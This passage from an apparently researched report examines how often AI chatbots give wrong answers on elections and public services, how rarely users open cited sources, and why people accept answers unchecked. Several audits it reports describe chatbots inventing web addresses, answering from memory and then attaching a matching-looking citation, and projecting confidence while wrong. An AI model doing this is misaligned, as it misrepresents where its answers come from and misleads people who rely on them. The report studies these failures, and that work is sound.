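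The same distinction affects how the chatbots rank. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode named the wrong district least often, but mainly because they usually didn't name one. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each named the wrong district for more than one address in five. Voters might notice a missing district, but a wrong one leads them to read about candidates they can't vote for.

### Whether citations exist and support the answer

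In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran an early test of citations by eight AI search tools. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the Columbia Journalism Review that March, the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times.

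The researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results, so the task was easy for an ordinary search engine. It was harder for some of the AI tools because certain publishers had blocked them from reading their sites. In those cases the right response was that the article could not be identified, but most of the tools guessed instead.

The tools in that test have since gone through several generations, and auditors have moved on to the harder question of whether cited pages support the answers. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, splits each summary into single claims and compares every claim with the full text of all the pages the summary cites. Counting claims this way, Xu and colleagues found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey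 of research on AI search.

A study for The New York Times in early 2026 found a much worse rate for Google's AI Overviews. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that 37% to 56% of answers were unsupported, depending on the model. The two results may be closer than they look, because one unsupported claim can make a whole answer count as unsupported. If 11% of claims lack support and are spread at random, an answer with four claims has a 37% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with seven has a 56% chance. Neither result can be compared with the Tow Center's 60% to measure progress, because tracing a quotation is a different task from supporting a claim.

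Models still invent web addresses, mainly when they answer from memory. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier medical evaluation in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while those that retrieved pages first invented none. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, found that models often gave no references unless the user asked for them, and that some of the references they gave were to articles or books that do not exist.

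A link in a chatbot's answer may be dead because the chatbot invented the address or because the website has deleted or moved the page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), which examines ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, separates the two cases by looking up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. An archived copy proves that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the chatbot probably invented the address, but this isn't certain because the archive misses some pages.

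Even when a cited page supports a claim, the model may not have used that page to write it. The April 2026 paper on reference hallucinations also cites research in which up to 57% of citations from retrieval systems were "post-rationalized", meaning the model wrote the answer from its training data and then attached a page that seemed to match. This matters most when a rule has changed. For example, a model may give last year's income limit from its training data and cite the current page, which lists a different one.

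A cited page can also support a false claim. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT cited a website that put the county in the wrong congressional district, and repeated the error. A voter who opened the link would have found the same wrong district. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner told Schaul and Duncan that he was "just a guy with a laptop".

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 real questions about politics, health and the environment. They estimated that AI had written about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited. That figure depends on a detection program, which can mistake human writing for AI writing, and AI-written pages aren't always wrong.

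A long list of official links does not guarantee a good answer. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations in response to the ordinary questions, 95% of them to government pages. Gemini gave 2,648, only 38% of them to government pages, and was nearly as accurate. The clearest warning sign was a lack of citations, since only a third of the answers without any were complete. Forum AI, a company that tests chatbots on news and politics, reported in May 2026 that the answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were among the most likely to hide factual errors, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

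People who use a telephone bot have no link to open to check its answer. The US Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits, introduced an AI bot on its national helpline in April 2025. That September, automated self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, later called the number about 25 times. In one call described in AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, the caller asked how to estimate their benefit, and the bot gave only general advice to visit the agency's website. When the caller repeated the question, the bot mentioned that the site offers estimates. On other calls, it couldn't answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors, or it confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment with different rules.

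AARP acknowledges that its test was not scientific, and a legal aid lawyer who had criticised the bot told AARP that the service had improved dramatically. But spoken answers are harder to check. To catch a wrong income limit, a caller has to remember it, find the right page on a large website and compare the two. Some people ring the helpline because they can't use the website.

### Why the error rates differ

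The scoring rule has the largest effect on the measured error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots were asked more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed if bias and poor choice of sources also counted. Whether a source is a poor choice is partly a matter of opinion, so the 36% figure is more useful for judging whether someone would learn the right voting rule.

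States United, a nonprofit that works on American elections, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers in January and February 2026. It counted as errors only factual claims that it could prove wrong, and found none in 402 responses. But when it asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 89% of the answers left out at least one candidate.

In October 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots' answers about how to vote in a study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. It found that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. NPR first reported the results, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays them. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's report.

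| Audit | Systems and date | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| de la Fuente and colleagues | Six models, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% (English) |
| | | The same, or incomplete | 29% (English) |
| Schaul and Duncan | Six chatbots, published October 2026 | Wrong congressional district | About 11% |
| | | Wrong district, or none given | About 59% |
| States United | ChatGPT and Google AI, early 2026 | Provable factual error | 0% |
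| Dewey Square Group | Seven chatbots, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| | | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Forum AI | Four chatbots, published May 2026 | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
| | | Factual error, bias or poor sources | 90% |
| CJR | Eight search tools, February 2025 | Misidentified news article | Over 60% |

The choice and wording of questions also affect how well models score. Utah asks postal voters to write four digits from an identity document on their ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without the digits if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature. Their three broader questions about voting by mail produced 36 responses. Nine of these mentioned the digits, and only four of the nine explained that the signature could serve instead. The models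 would have scored well on Utah in an audit made up of direct questions, but voters who have never heard of the four digits can only ask the broader ones.

Older models generally did worse. In January 2024, researchers and journalists tested five leading models on election questions. Half of the answers were inaccurate, according to Fast Company's *How AI chatbots could improve civic engagement in the 2024 election* (2024). AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024) reports that none of the five correctly stated that Texas bans campaign hats at polling places. States United's first round, in autumn 2025, found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. Its later round found none, which looks like rapid progress.

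Some of that progress is real, but the two rounds aren't directly comparable. The first covered six states and the second only three. During the second, Google also stopped writing summaries for many election questions and returned only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists, which contain no statements about voting that could be wrong. By October, Dewey Square Group was finding wrong or outdated information in one in ten of ChatGPT's answers to voting questions, one in four of Copilot's and one in three of Claude's.

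The results also depend partly on chance, because chatbots such as MyCity can give different answers to the same question, and the Tow Center and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked each system each question only once. A gap of two or three points between two models could easily be luck, though a gap of 25 points is unlikely to be.

### Why a wrong answer is not yet over-reliance

An audit counts right and wrong answers, which are the row totals in the first section's table of 100 hypothetical answers. It can't fill in the columns for accepting and rejecting, because no users took part. LITRG's testers already knew the rule on gifts, and none of them acted on the chatbot's capital gains answer. If every real user had checked that answer, there would have been no over-reliance on it, even though it was wrong.

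The row totals may also differ from what the public sees. The Open Data Institute's researchers generated nine questions from every page they copied, so a page that few people need counted as much as one that millions need. It is also unclear how many people ask chatbots about elections. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information, while Wilkins cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of voters had asked a chatbot. Some of the gap may be because some people count reading a search engine's AI summaries as using AI.

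Studies of real users can also show better results than the audits suggest. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the internet themselves. This is compatible with the audits, because people who search for themselves also find inaccurate pages or misread what they find. An error rate of 12% therefore needs to be compared with whatever the person would have done otherwise, and none of the election audits above included that comparison.

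## Click records and surveys on whether people open the sources

Click records add to audits by showing whether people open the cited page, which is the easiest way to check an answer. In every large record so far, people rarely do. How much over-reliance this implies depends on what people do instead, which the records mostly don't cover.

### Google's AI summaries

*Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), from the American nonprofit Pew Research Center, contains the best-known click record. In March 2025, 900 American adults let an app record the pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 18% produced an AI summary. When a summary appeared, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was none. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits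 with a summary, compared with 16% without one.

Pew's researchers inferred clicks from the addresses each person visited. They ran every search again in April and counted a click if the person's next address matched a link on the page. The April page may have differed from the one the person saw in March. The researchers also matched only the first three links in each summary, so they would have missed clicks on a fourth or fifth. The 1% figure is therefore probably too low, but it is unclear by how much.

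The gap between 8% and 15% might also come from differences between the searches. Google wrote a summary for 53% of searches with ten or more words but only 8% of those with one or two. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while someone who types a long question may only want the answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) adjusted the same data for the length and wording of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained but was smaller for longer searches. Questions about benefits or visas tend to be long, so summaries may reduce clicks less for them than for searches in general.

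Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether the summaries cause the drop, with grants from the Indian School of Business, where Agarwal works. They recruited Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. The extension hid Google's summaries for 374 people and changed nothing for 396. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. The summaries cut clicks by about 38%, which the researchers later revised to 39.8%. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page. People whose summaries were hidden were just as satisfied with Google, and hardly any of them noticed a change.

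The two studies found an effect in the same direction but different click rates. In the experiment, 28% of searches with a visible summary led to at least one outside click, while Pew's figures add up to about 9%. Agarwal and Sen recorded each click directly, whereas Pew's method misses some. People who take surveys for money on desktop computers may also click more than others.

Few of the clicks in the experiment went to the cited pages. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen wrote that links inside the summaries received about 8% of all clicks. If that share holds for searches with a summary, people clicked a cited link about 3 times per 100 such searches.

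### Chatbots

In the largest study of chatbot sessions, *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used commercial records of desktop browsing in American households from October 2024 to July 2025. They divided the ChatGPT traffic into 409,133 sessions, starting a new session whenever someone switched conversations or returned to one after more than an hour. A recorded visit to an outside website followed from 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Nearly three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no such visit in the ten months.

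The comparison with Google is weaker evidence that ChatGPT users neglect sources than it seems. People often search Google to reach a particular website, while many ChatGPT sessions are for tasks like rewriting an email, where the answer may contain no links. The records include the addresses people visited but not what they typed, so Shi and colleagues could not exclude those sessions.

Leaked OpenAI figures for one publisher, described by Search Engine Journal, cover only conversations in which a link appeared. ChatGPT linked to the publisher's most successful page in 185,000 conversations, and people clicked the link in about 2% of them. One page from one publisher is weak evidence, but the figure suggests that missing links are not the main reason for low click rates.

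These rates also depend on how a chatbot displays its links. In May 2026 ChatGPT began to show more prominent links to brands, and visits from ChatGPT to other websites rose by about 150% within a week, according to Similarweb data reported by Search Engine Roundtable. If the share of sessions that include such a visit rose by the same percentage, it would go from 5.4% to 13.5%. But about 60% of the visits after the change went to brands' homepages, which rarely contain the passage needed to confirm an answer.

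For *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots in turn and judge whether the answers were accurate. They recorded how often the students clicked a reference or hovered over it, which opens a preview in most of the chatbots. Both rates stayed below 25% for every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5.

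The low rates are more striking because the students were told to judge accuracy, and so should have checked more than usual. But the questions were on subjects such as why leaves change colour, and the students lost nothing if an answer was wrong.

A sample of 12 students can show that some people ignore references even when asked to judge accuracy, but not how common this is. Each student makes up more than 8% of the sample, so one or two students who clicked often could account for ChatGPT's entire 12%. Even if none of the 12 had clicked anything, as many as one in five similar students could plausibly do so. The sample is far too small to rank the nine chatbots.

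### What people say they do

People report clicking on sources much more often than click records show. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on an online survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries: Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. The polling company YouGov ran the survey for the University of Copenhagen and the Reuters Institute, which is part of the University of Oxford. Of those who had seen an AI answer in their search results in the past week, 33% said they always or often click its links, 37% said sometimes, and 28% said rarely or never.

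The Association of Online Publishers, which represents British publishers, commissioned a survey from the polling company Ipsos. Reeves (2026) presents the results on the association's behalf in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*. In the survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary and 37% for AI Mode. The association's members lose income when people don't click, so they have an interest in low figures. Reeves doesn't give the number of people surveyed. The question was about links to news and other media, and people may treat a link to a tax office differently.

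The Ipsos results also suggest that people click less as they get used to these tools. Around a quarter of those who used AI Mode about once a month said they finished their search inside it, compared with almost 40% of daily users. Reeves concludes that familiarity makes users complacent. But daily users may ask more trivial questions, and the survey did not follow the same people over time.

In a 2026 survey in 27 countries, reported by The Decoder, 4% of people said they always or often click from AI chatbots to the original sources. The 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots, so it can't be compared with the 33% or the 26%.

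### Why people who trust AI answers say they click more

In the Reuters Institute's survey, 46% of people who trusted AI answers said they always or often click the links, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them. Taken at face value, this would mean that the people most exposed to over-reliance are also the most careful about checking sources.

The report suggests that people may click to read more, not to test the answer. That would explain why clicking is associated with trust, since someone who finds a summary useful has a reason to read further. Someone who distrusts it can scroll past to the ordinary results, and a survey about links in the summary would then count them as a person who rarely clicks. The sites people visit from ChatGPT also fit this explanation. Shi and colleagues found that ChatGPT sent a larger share of its visits than Google did to online tools, where people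 often go to do something, though it also sent more to reference and academic sites.

Over-reporting clearly raises the overall survey figures. If the 33% who say they always or often click did so only half the time, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone saw the same number of summaries, cited links would get about 17 clicks per 100 visits. Pew recorded 1, and Agarwal and Sen's figures imply about 3. Part of the gap may arise because people count clicks on ordinary results, which are more common. But over-reporting can explain the difference between the 46% and the 20% only if people who trust the answers exaggerate more. They might, since someone who has just said they trust an AI answer may want to add that they check it.

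A more general explanation is that some people are keener internet users, and so both trust AI more and click more links. Age is a rough way to test this. Nearly 40% of the youngest group in the survey said they click often, compared with 28% of those aged 55 and over, and younger people were also slightly more trusting. But even if everyone who trusted the answers were young and everyone who distrusted them were old, age would account for only about 12 points of the 26-point gap between them. Keenness could still matter in ways that age doesn't capture.

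Agarwal and Sen's experiment is a better test because they asked people how much they trusted AI-generated information and then recorded their clicks. Among people who could see the summaries, those with high trust made about 0.10 fewer outside clicks per search than the rest, a large difference given the average of 0.38. Among people whose summaries were hidden, the difference was only about 0.02. High-trust users did not click more in either group, which suggests that they are not keener clickers in general. Chance could explain why the difference was smaller when the summaries were hidden, but it is unlikely to explain the lower clicking among high-trust users who saw them.

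The two studies measure slightly different things. Agarwal and Sen counted clicks on any outside link and asked about AI information in general. High-trust users could click more of the links inside summaries, but there are too few of those clicks to reverse the overall result. Most likely, the survey's pattern combines exaggeration with continued reading, and people who trust AI check sources less.

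The Reuters Institute also says that clicking may build trust, because people who open the links see that the pages match the answers. A survey that asks about clicking and trust at the same time can't rule this out. The link between the two is less clear in the Ipsos survey, where about a third of people said they felt no need to click when they completely distrusted the source, and the same share said so when they completely trusted it. But Ipsos asked about trust in the source, whereas the Reuters Institute asked about trust in the AI answer. A well-known name beside an answer may reassure people enough that they don't open the page.

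### What a click measures

A click is only the first step of verification. A person who follows a link to a benefits page may compare the income limit with the chatbot's figure, skim the page, or go straight to the application form. Each is recorded as one click. Time spent on the page would help distinguish them, but imperfectly, because filling in a form also takes time. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in time spent on a website between people who could see the summaries and people who couldn't, so people who still click when they can see the summaries do not seem to be more careful.

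People can also check an answer without clicking a link. Jake Moffatt phoned Air Canada, which a click record would not include. Others ask a relative, read a letter they already have, or type the tax office's address into the browser. Browsing records also leave out the previews that Ouyang and Narechania's students could open by hovering, although a preview may be enough to reveal a wrong date.

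Searching elsewhere is the most common other way users could have checked an answer. In Shi and colleagues' records, someone in the household used Google, Bing or Yahoo within half an hour before or after 79% of ChatGPT sessions. Some of those searches were surely checks, but people often search for other reasons when they are at a computer, and a search made before the session cannot have been a check on its answer. The share of sessions that went unchecked could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth, if all these searches were checks, to about 95%, if none were. Checks made by telephone or on websites whose addresses users typed in directly could push the lower figure down further.

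In the Ipsos survey, ChatGPT users were twice as likely as AI Mode users to say they would next ask the chatbot a follow-up question. A follow-up question isn't an independent check, though it may feel like one, as one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* discovered.

Many answers also need no check. UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate that as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. Plenty of those people wanted a football score or a spelling and got it, which isn't over-reliance. None of these records show which answers were wrong.

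### Whether people check more when the stakes are high

Researchers can't tell from an average click rate whether people check the answers that matter most. Suppose 5 in every 100 questions are about something serious, such as a visa. A person who opens the sources for exactly those five has a click rate of 5%. So does a person who opens the sources for five answers at random, but that person will usually leave all five serious answers unchecked. To tell these two people apart, researchers need click rates by type of question.

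Shi and colleagues provide the closest evidence on public information services. They could not see the questions, so they classified each ChatGPT session by the other websites the household visited shortly before and after. When most of those were government or institutional sites, 9.3% of sessions led to an outside visit, compared with 5.4% overall. This might suggest that people check more when dealing with official bodies.

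There are good reasons to doubt it. The researchers moved American government (.gov) sites into a category with encyclopedias, dictionaries and health reference sites, so the 9.3% covers public institutions outside .gov, such as the World Health Organization. The category that contains the American tax and benefits agencies had a rate of only 5.5%. Part of the higher figure may also be circular, because following a link to an official site and then browsing it would have made the session look like a government one. The highest rates, around 12%, were for sessions near programming and academic sites, where people may need the page itself and not just reassurance about an answer.

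Pew had people's search terms, so its researchers could in principle separate tax questions from football scores. But a 1% click rate on about 12,600 searches with summaries is only about 130 clicks, and few of those would have concerned tax or benefits. Sites ending in .gov made up 6% of the sources cited in the summaries, compared with 2% in ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen plan to break down their results by type of search. Official chatbots offer a cleaner comparison because most questions to them concern a rule or an entitlement, and some government pilots have recorded how often people use the links.

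So far, the main evidence that people check AI answers more carefully when the stakes are higher is what they say about themselves. In the Reuters Institute's survey, many people wrote that they use AI answers as a first pass and look elsewhere to confirm them, especially on health and politics. The report doesn't give the number who said this, and people in the same survey appear to have overstated how often they click. They may plausibly take more care over a medicine than over a film, but whether they take enough care over an income limit depends on whether they realise that the answer could be wrong in their case.

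## Why people accept an answer without checking it

The simplest explanation for over-reliance is that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain. Checking takes time and most answers are right, so even a careful person has some reason to skip it.

### When checking pays

Suppose a person believes that an answer has a chance p of being wrong. A check would reveal the error with probability d, acting on the error would cost them L, and the check itself costs c in time and effort. On average a check saves p × d × L, so it pays when:

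p × d × L > c

Suppose a wrong answer about a benefit would cost someone £500. Checking the answer takes ten minutes, which they value at £2, and catches four errors in five. Checking is worthwhile if they think the chance of an error is above 0.5%, since 0.005 × 0.8 × £500 = £2. Someone who thinks one answer in 50 is wrong can expect a check to save them £8, for £2 worth of their time. But someone who believes that an official answer cannot be wrong puts the chance of an error at zero, and won't check however much is at stake.

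If an answer omits an exception that appears on a different page, reading the cited page might reveal the problem only one time in ten. Reading it would then be worthwhile only if p exceeded 4%. Checking is also harder or more expensive for people with poor connections, costly mobile data or few reference sources, a problem that *Alignment Debt* (2025) describes. If the check cost £10, the threshold in the benefit example would rise to 2.5%.

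*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) describes five studies testing whether people over-rely on AI less when checking its advice takes less effort or brings a larger reward. The 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, they accepted wrong advice as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance because following it was much less work than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell when the researchers made the explanations easier to follow, and when they paid more for correct answers.

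Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is a choice that depends on the effort of checking and the reward for being right, rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. The maze results support that, but a maze is unusually easy to check. Anyone who traces the route carefully will find the mistake, whereas a wrong tax rule can still look right after three readings. When the researchers varied the pay, they told participants what a correct answer was worth, but a business owner who asks about VAT may not know that £500 depends on the answer.

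The formula also seems to predict far more checking than the click records show. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*), 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, which presumably means more often than once in 200 answers. If people applied that belief to each answer, most of them would check the answers to nearly all £500 questions.

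Some people may weigh the effort of checking an answer against the possible loss if it is wrong. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they do it at least some of the time, and many ordinary questions aren't worth a check. But some people told Kelley and colleagues that they check only when a result looks suspicious, which suggests that a general belief about AI isn't enough for them to judge how likely a particular answer is to be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on chatbots that organisations offer to the public, cites evidence that people seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them. People who never ask won't weigh the effort against the loss, and psychological explanations mostly address why nothing prompts them to ask.

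### Attention and automation bias

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms long before they studied it in chatbots. The standard review is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than it needs, and it occurs mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. It leads people to overlook problems the machine did not flag, or to follow wrong advice even when better information is available.

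In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among both experts and beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They attribute both to people directing their attention away from whatever the machine seems to have covered.

Automation bias applies fairly easily to public information. A person who asks how to claim a benefit may not think to look for a deadline if the answer doesn't mention one. Complacency applies less well, because a pilot watches instruments for hours while a chatbot user reads one answer and leaves. It may still describe someone who asks a chatbot a quick question while filling out a tax return.

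The attention account can be reconciled with the maze studies, although it seems to imply that higher pay shouldn't help people who can't stop themselves from over-relying. An instruction to be careful changes neither the effort of checking nor the reward for it, while a bonus changes the reward. Attention is also part of the effort. For someone with three forms to finish by midnight, ten minutes spent reading are worth much more than £2.

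### Fluent wording as a sign of truth

In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against a white background. People judged the harder-to-read statements true about half the time, as if guessing, and the easier-to-read ones true more often. They seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of truth.

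Trusting an answer because it is well written used to make more sense. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that polished prose once took education and editing to produce, so it was an imperfect but real sign that the writer was competent. A tax leaflet in clear, correct English probably came from someone who knew about tax. Language models make the same polish easy to produce whether or not the content is right, so it is now weak evidence of competence.

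Zhang and colleagues also asked 81 people to rate true passages and fluent fabrications. Without labels or other signals, people gave the fabrications an average of 6.28 and the true passages 5.78, a difference small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that readers could not tell the two apart, but weaker evidence that fluency was the reason, because nobody rated a clumsily written version of the same claims.

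Length may also make an answer more convincing. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a small study in which people assessed chatbot answers, everyone who assessed one particular answer associated the amount of text with its quality. The study suggests that a longer answer may also make contradictions harder to find. If so, adding detail could make an answer more convincing while lowering the chance that a check reveals its errors.

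### Trust borrowed from an institution

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. When a system is too complicated to understand fully, trust guides how much people rely on it. In one of the paper's examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

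Lee and See add that trust should be specific as well as calibrated, meaning that it should be higher for the things a system does well than for the things it does badly. A person whose trust in a chatbot is correct on average may still trust it equally on library hours and capital gains tax, and so check its answers on library hours too often and its answers on tax too rarely.

People can base their trust in a system on its past performance, on how it works, or on what its makers designed it to do. Users of public information services often can't judge a chatbot's past performance, because wrong answers can go unnoticed, and few know how a language model works. They are left to rely on the chatbot's purpose, which is reassuring when a government provides it. Lee and See describe a similar pattern among people operating a simulated plant, who began with high trust in its automation after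 reading a description of its purpose.

People may also trust something because of the category it belongs to. They trust an engineer they have never met because they know that engineers have to qualify and that regulators oversee them. Similarly, a taxpayer who has used GOV.UK pages for years without trouble may extend that trust to a GOV.UK chatbot. Officials write and review the pages before publication, but a language model writes each chatbot answer on the spot and no official sees it first, so trust in the chatbot is much less justified.

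In the formula, the name lowers p without changing how often the chatbot is wrong. Publicity can strengthen this effect. Blanchard and colleagues warn that an organisation's marketing can suppress the scepticism its disclaimer is meant to create. This may have happened in New York City, which described MyCity as trained to provide official information.

Lee and See argue that trust based on a system's category is also fragile, because one bad experience can convince a person that the system never belonged in that category. A user who catches an official chatbot in an error might then reject its correct answers, or start to doubt the ordinary guidance pages too.

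These explanations are still mostly theory. Blanchard and colleagues call the effect of a branded interface "understudied", and they found few direct studies of real people using an organisation's own chatbot. In the GOV.UK Chat pilot, however, some users dismissed the risk of error because of the GOV.UK name. To measure the effect, researchers would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without an official name and record how many checked it.

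### How not checking sustains itself

People who underestimate the chance that an answer is wrong would normally correct this through experience, but they learn very little from answers they don't check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) builds this into a simulation of 400 people who repeatedly choose to solve a problem alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. Those who check learn whether the answer was right, while those who accept it get weaker and more favourable feedback. Similarly, a person whose application is approved may never hear about a larger payment they could have claimed.

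If partly right answers are left aside, checking beats accepting in this model when

p × e × s > c

where e is the chance of detecting a wrong answer and s is the chance that the person then finds the right one without help. The payoff from a right answer is set at 1. The extra term s matters for public information. A tenant may discover that a chatbot is wrong about eviction notices and still be unable to work out the correct rule, so that the check saves them less than the first formula implies.

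Biswas then let the simulated people see what their neighbours did, and made accepting an answer more attractive when more neighbours accepted without checking. Over-reliance rose from about 30 to about 51 accepted errors per 100 tasks, with partly right answers counted as half an error. The rise follows from the assumption that people copy each other, and Biswas presents the model as a way to isolate mechanisms, not a forecast. Copying is plausible in an office where colleagues can see each other's screens. It may matter less for someone asking about a benefit alone at home, although hearing a friend say the chatbot was quick and helpful could have a similar effect.

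### What happens as accuracy rises

People have good reason to check a chatbot less as its answers become more accurate. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) notes that people who have always found an assistant right can sensibly copy its answers, while people who have seen an automated aid make a mistake check it more. It also proposes an "accuracy paradox", in which people learn less about judging for themselves from a perfect assistant than from one they know to be fallible, because they check it less. If that is right, people could get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as they check less. The paper supports the idea with a simulation and describes an experiment that could test it.

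The benefit of higher accuracy could therefore be smaller than it looks, or disappear. The table uses illustrative numbers for 100,000 answers. It assumes that a check catches 80% of errors and that people are equally likely to check right and wrong answers.

| Answers that are wrong | Users who check | Errors caught | Errors undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 4% | Nobody | 0 | 4,000 |
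| 10% | 30% | 2,400 | 7,600 |
| 4% | 10% | 320 | 3,680 |

In the first two rows, the better chatbot leaves twice as many undetected errors as the worse one because everyone stopped checking. People who warn that accuracy makes users complacent fear this outcome, but it requires an extreme change in behaviour. If nobody checks the better chatbot, it does more harm than the worse one only if more than 75% of users were checking before.

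In the last two rows, fewer users check answers to begin with. Two thirds of those who checked have stopped, yet undetected errors still fall by more than half. Checking caught only 24% of errors at first, so its decline has little effect. The click records can't show which pair of rows is closer to real life, but nothing in them suggests that three quarters of users compare each answer with a source.

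If people act on every error they miss, the over-reliance rate rises from 76% of wrong answers in the third row to 92% in the fourth, while the number of people misled falls by more than half. A government that reported only the rate would make the service look worse when it had improved.

The better chatbot could also attract more questions. If it attracted three times as many, the undetected errors would rise from 3,680 to 11,040, more than the original 7,600. Whether that is worse for the public depends on what the new users would have done without the chatbot.

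The formula also helps show when checking less is sensible and when it is careless. If d is 0.8 and c is £2, a 10% error rate makes a check worthwhile for any question where a mistake would cost more than £25. At a 4% error rate, that threshold rises to £62.50. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 4%, people can sensibly stop checking answers where a mistake would cost £40. If they also stop checking answers where a mistake would cost £500, they give up an average saving of £16 per question to avoid £2 of effort.

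### Whether not checking is a mistake

People have always relied on official leaflets and helplines without checking them, and few would call that a mistake. Nobody can verify everything, and public information services exist partly to spare people that work. On this view, someone who accepts a government chatbot's answer is treating it like a leaflet, and it is unfair to call this over-reliance only because a computer wrote the text.

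A leaflet gives everyone the same text. Accountants and advice charities read it as well as the public, and if one of them finds an error, the department can correct it for all later readers. A chatbot writes a new answer for each person, so one user may get a right answer and the next a wrong one, as The Markup's staff found when they asked MyCity about housing vouchers.

Chatbot and helpline answers both vary, since a helpline's answer depends on who picks up the phone. The Navy's staff gave Charles Richmond an out-of-date rule, and a different clerk might not have. But an unsure member of staff can hesitate, ask for a missing fact or fetch a colleague, each of which prompts the caller to be careful. The models in the Open Data Institute's audit almost never declined to answer.

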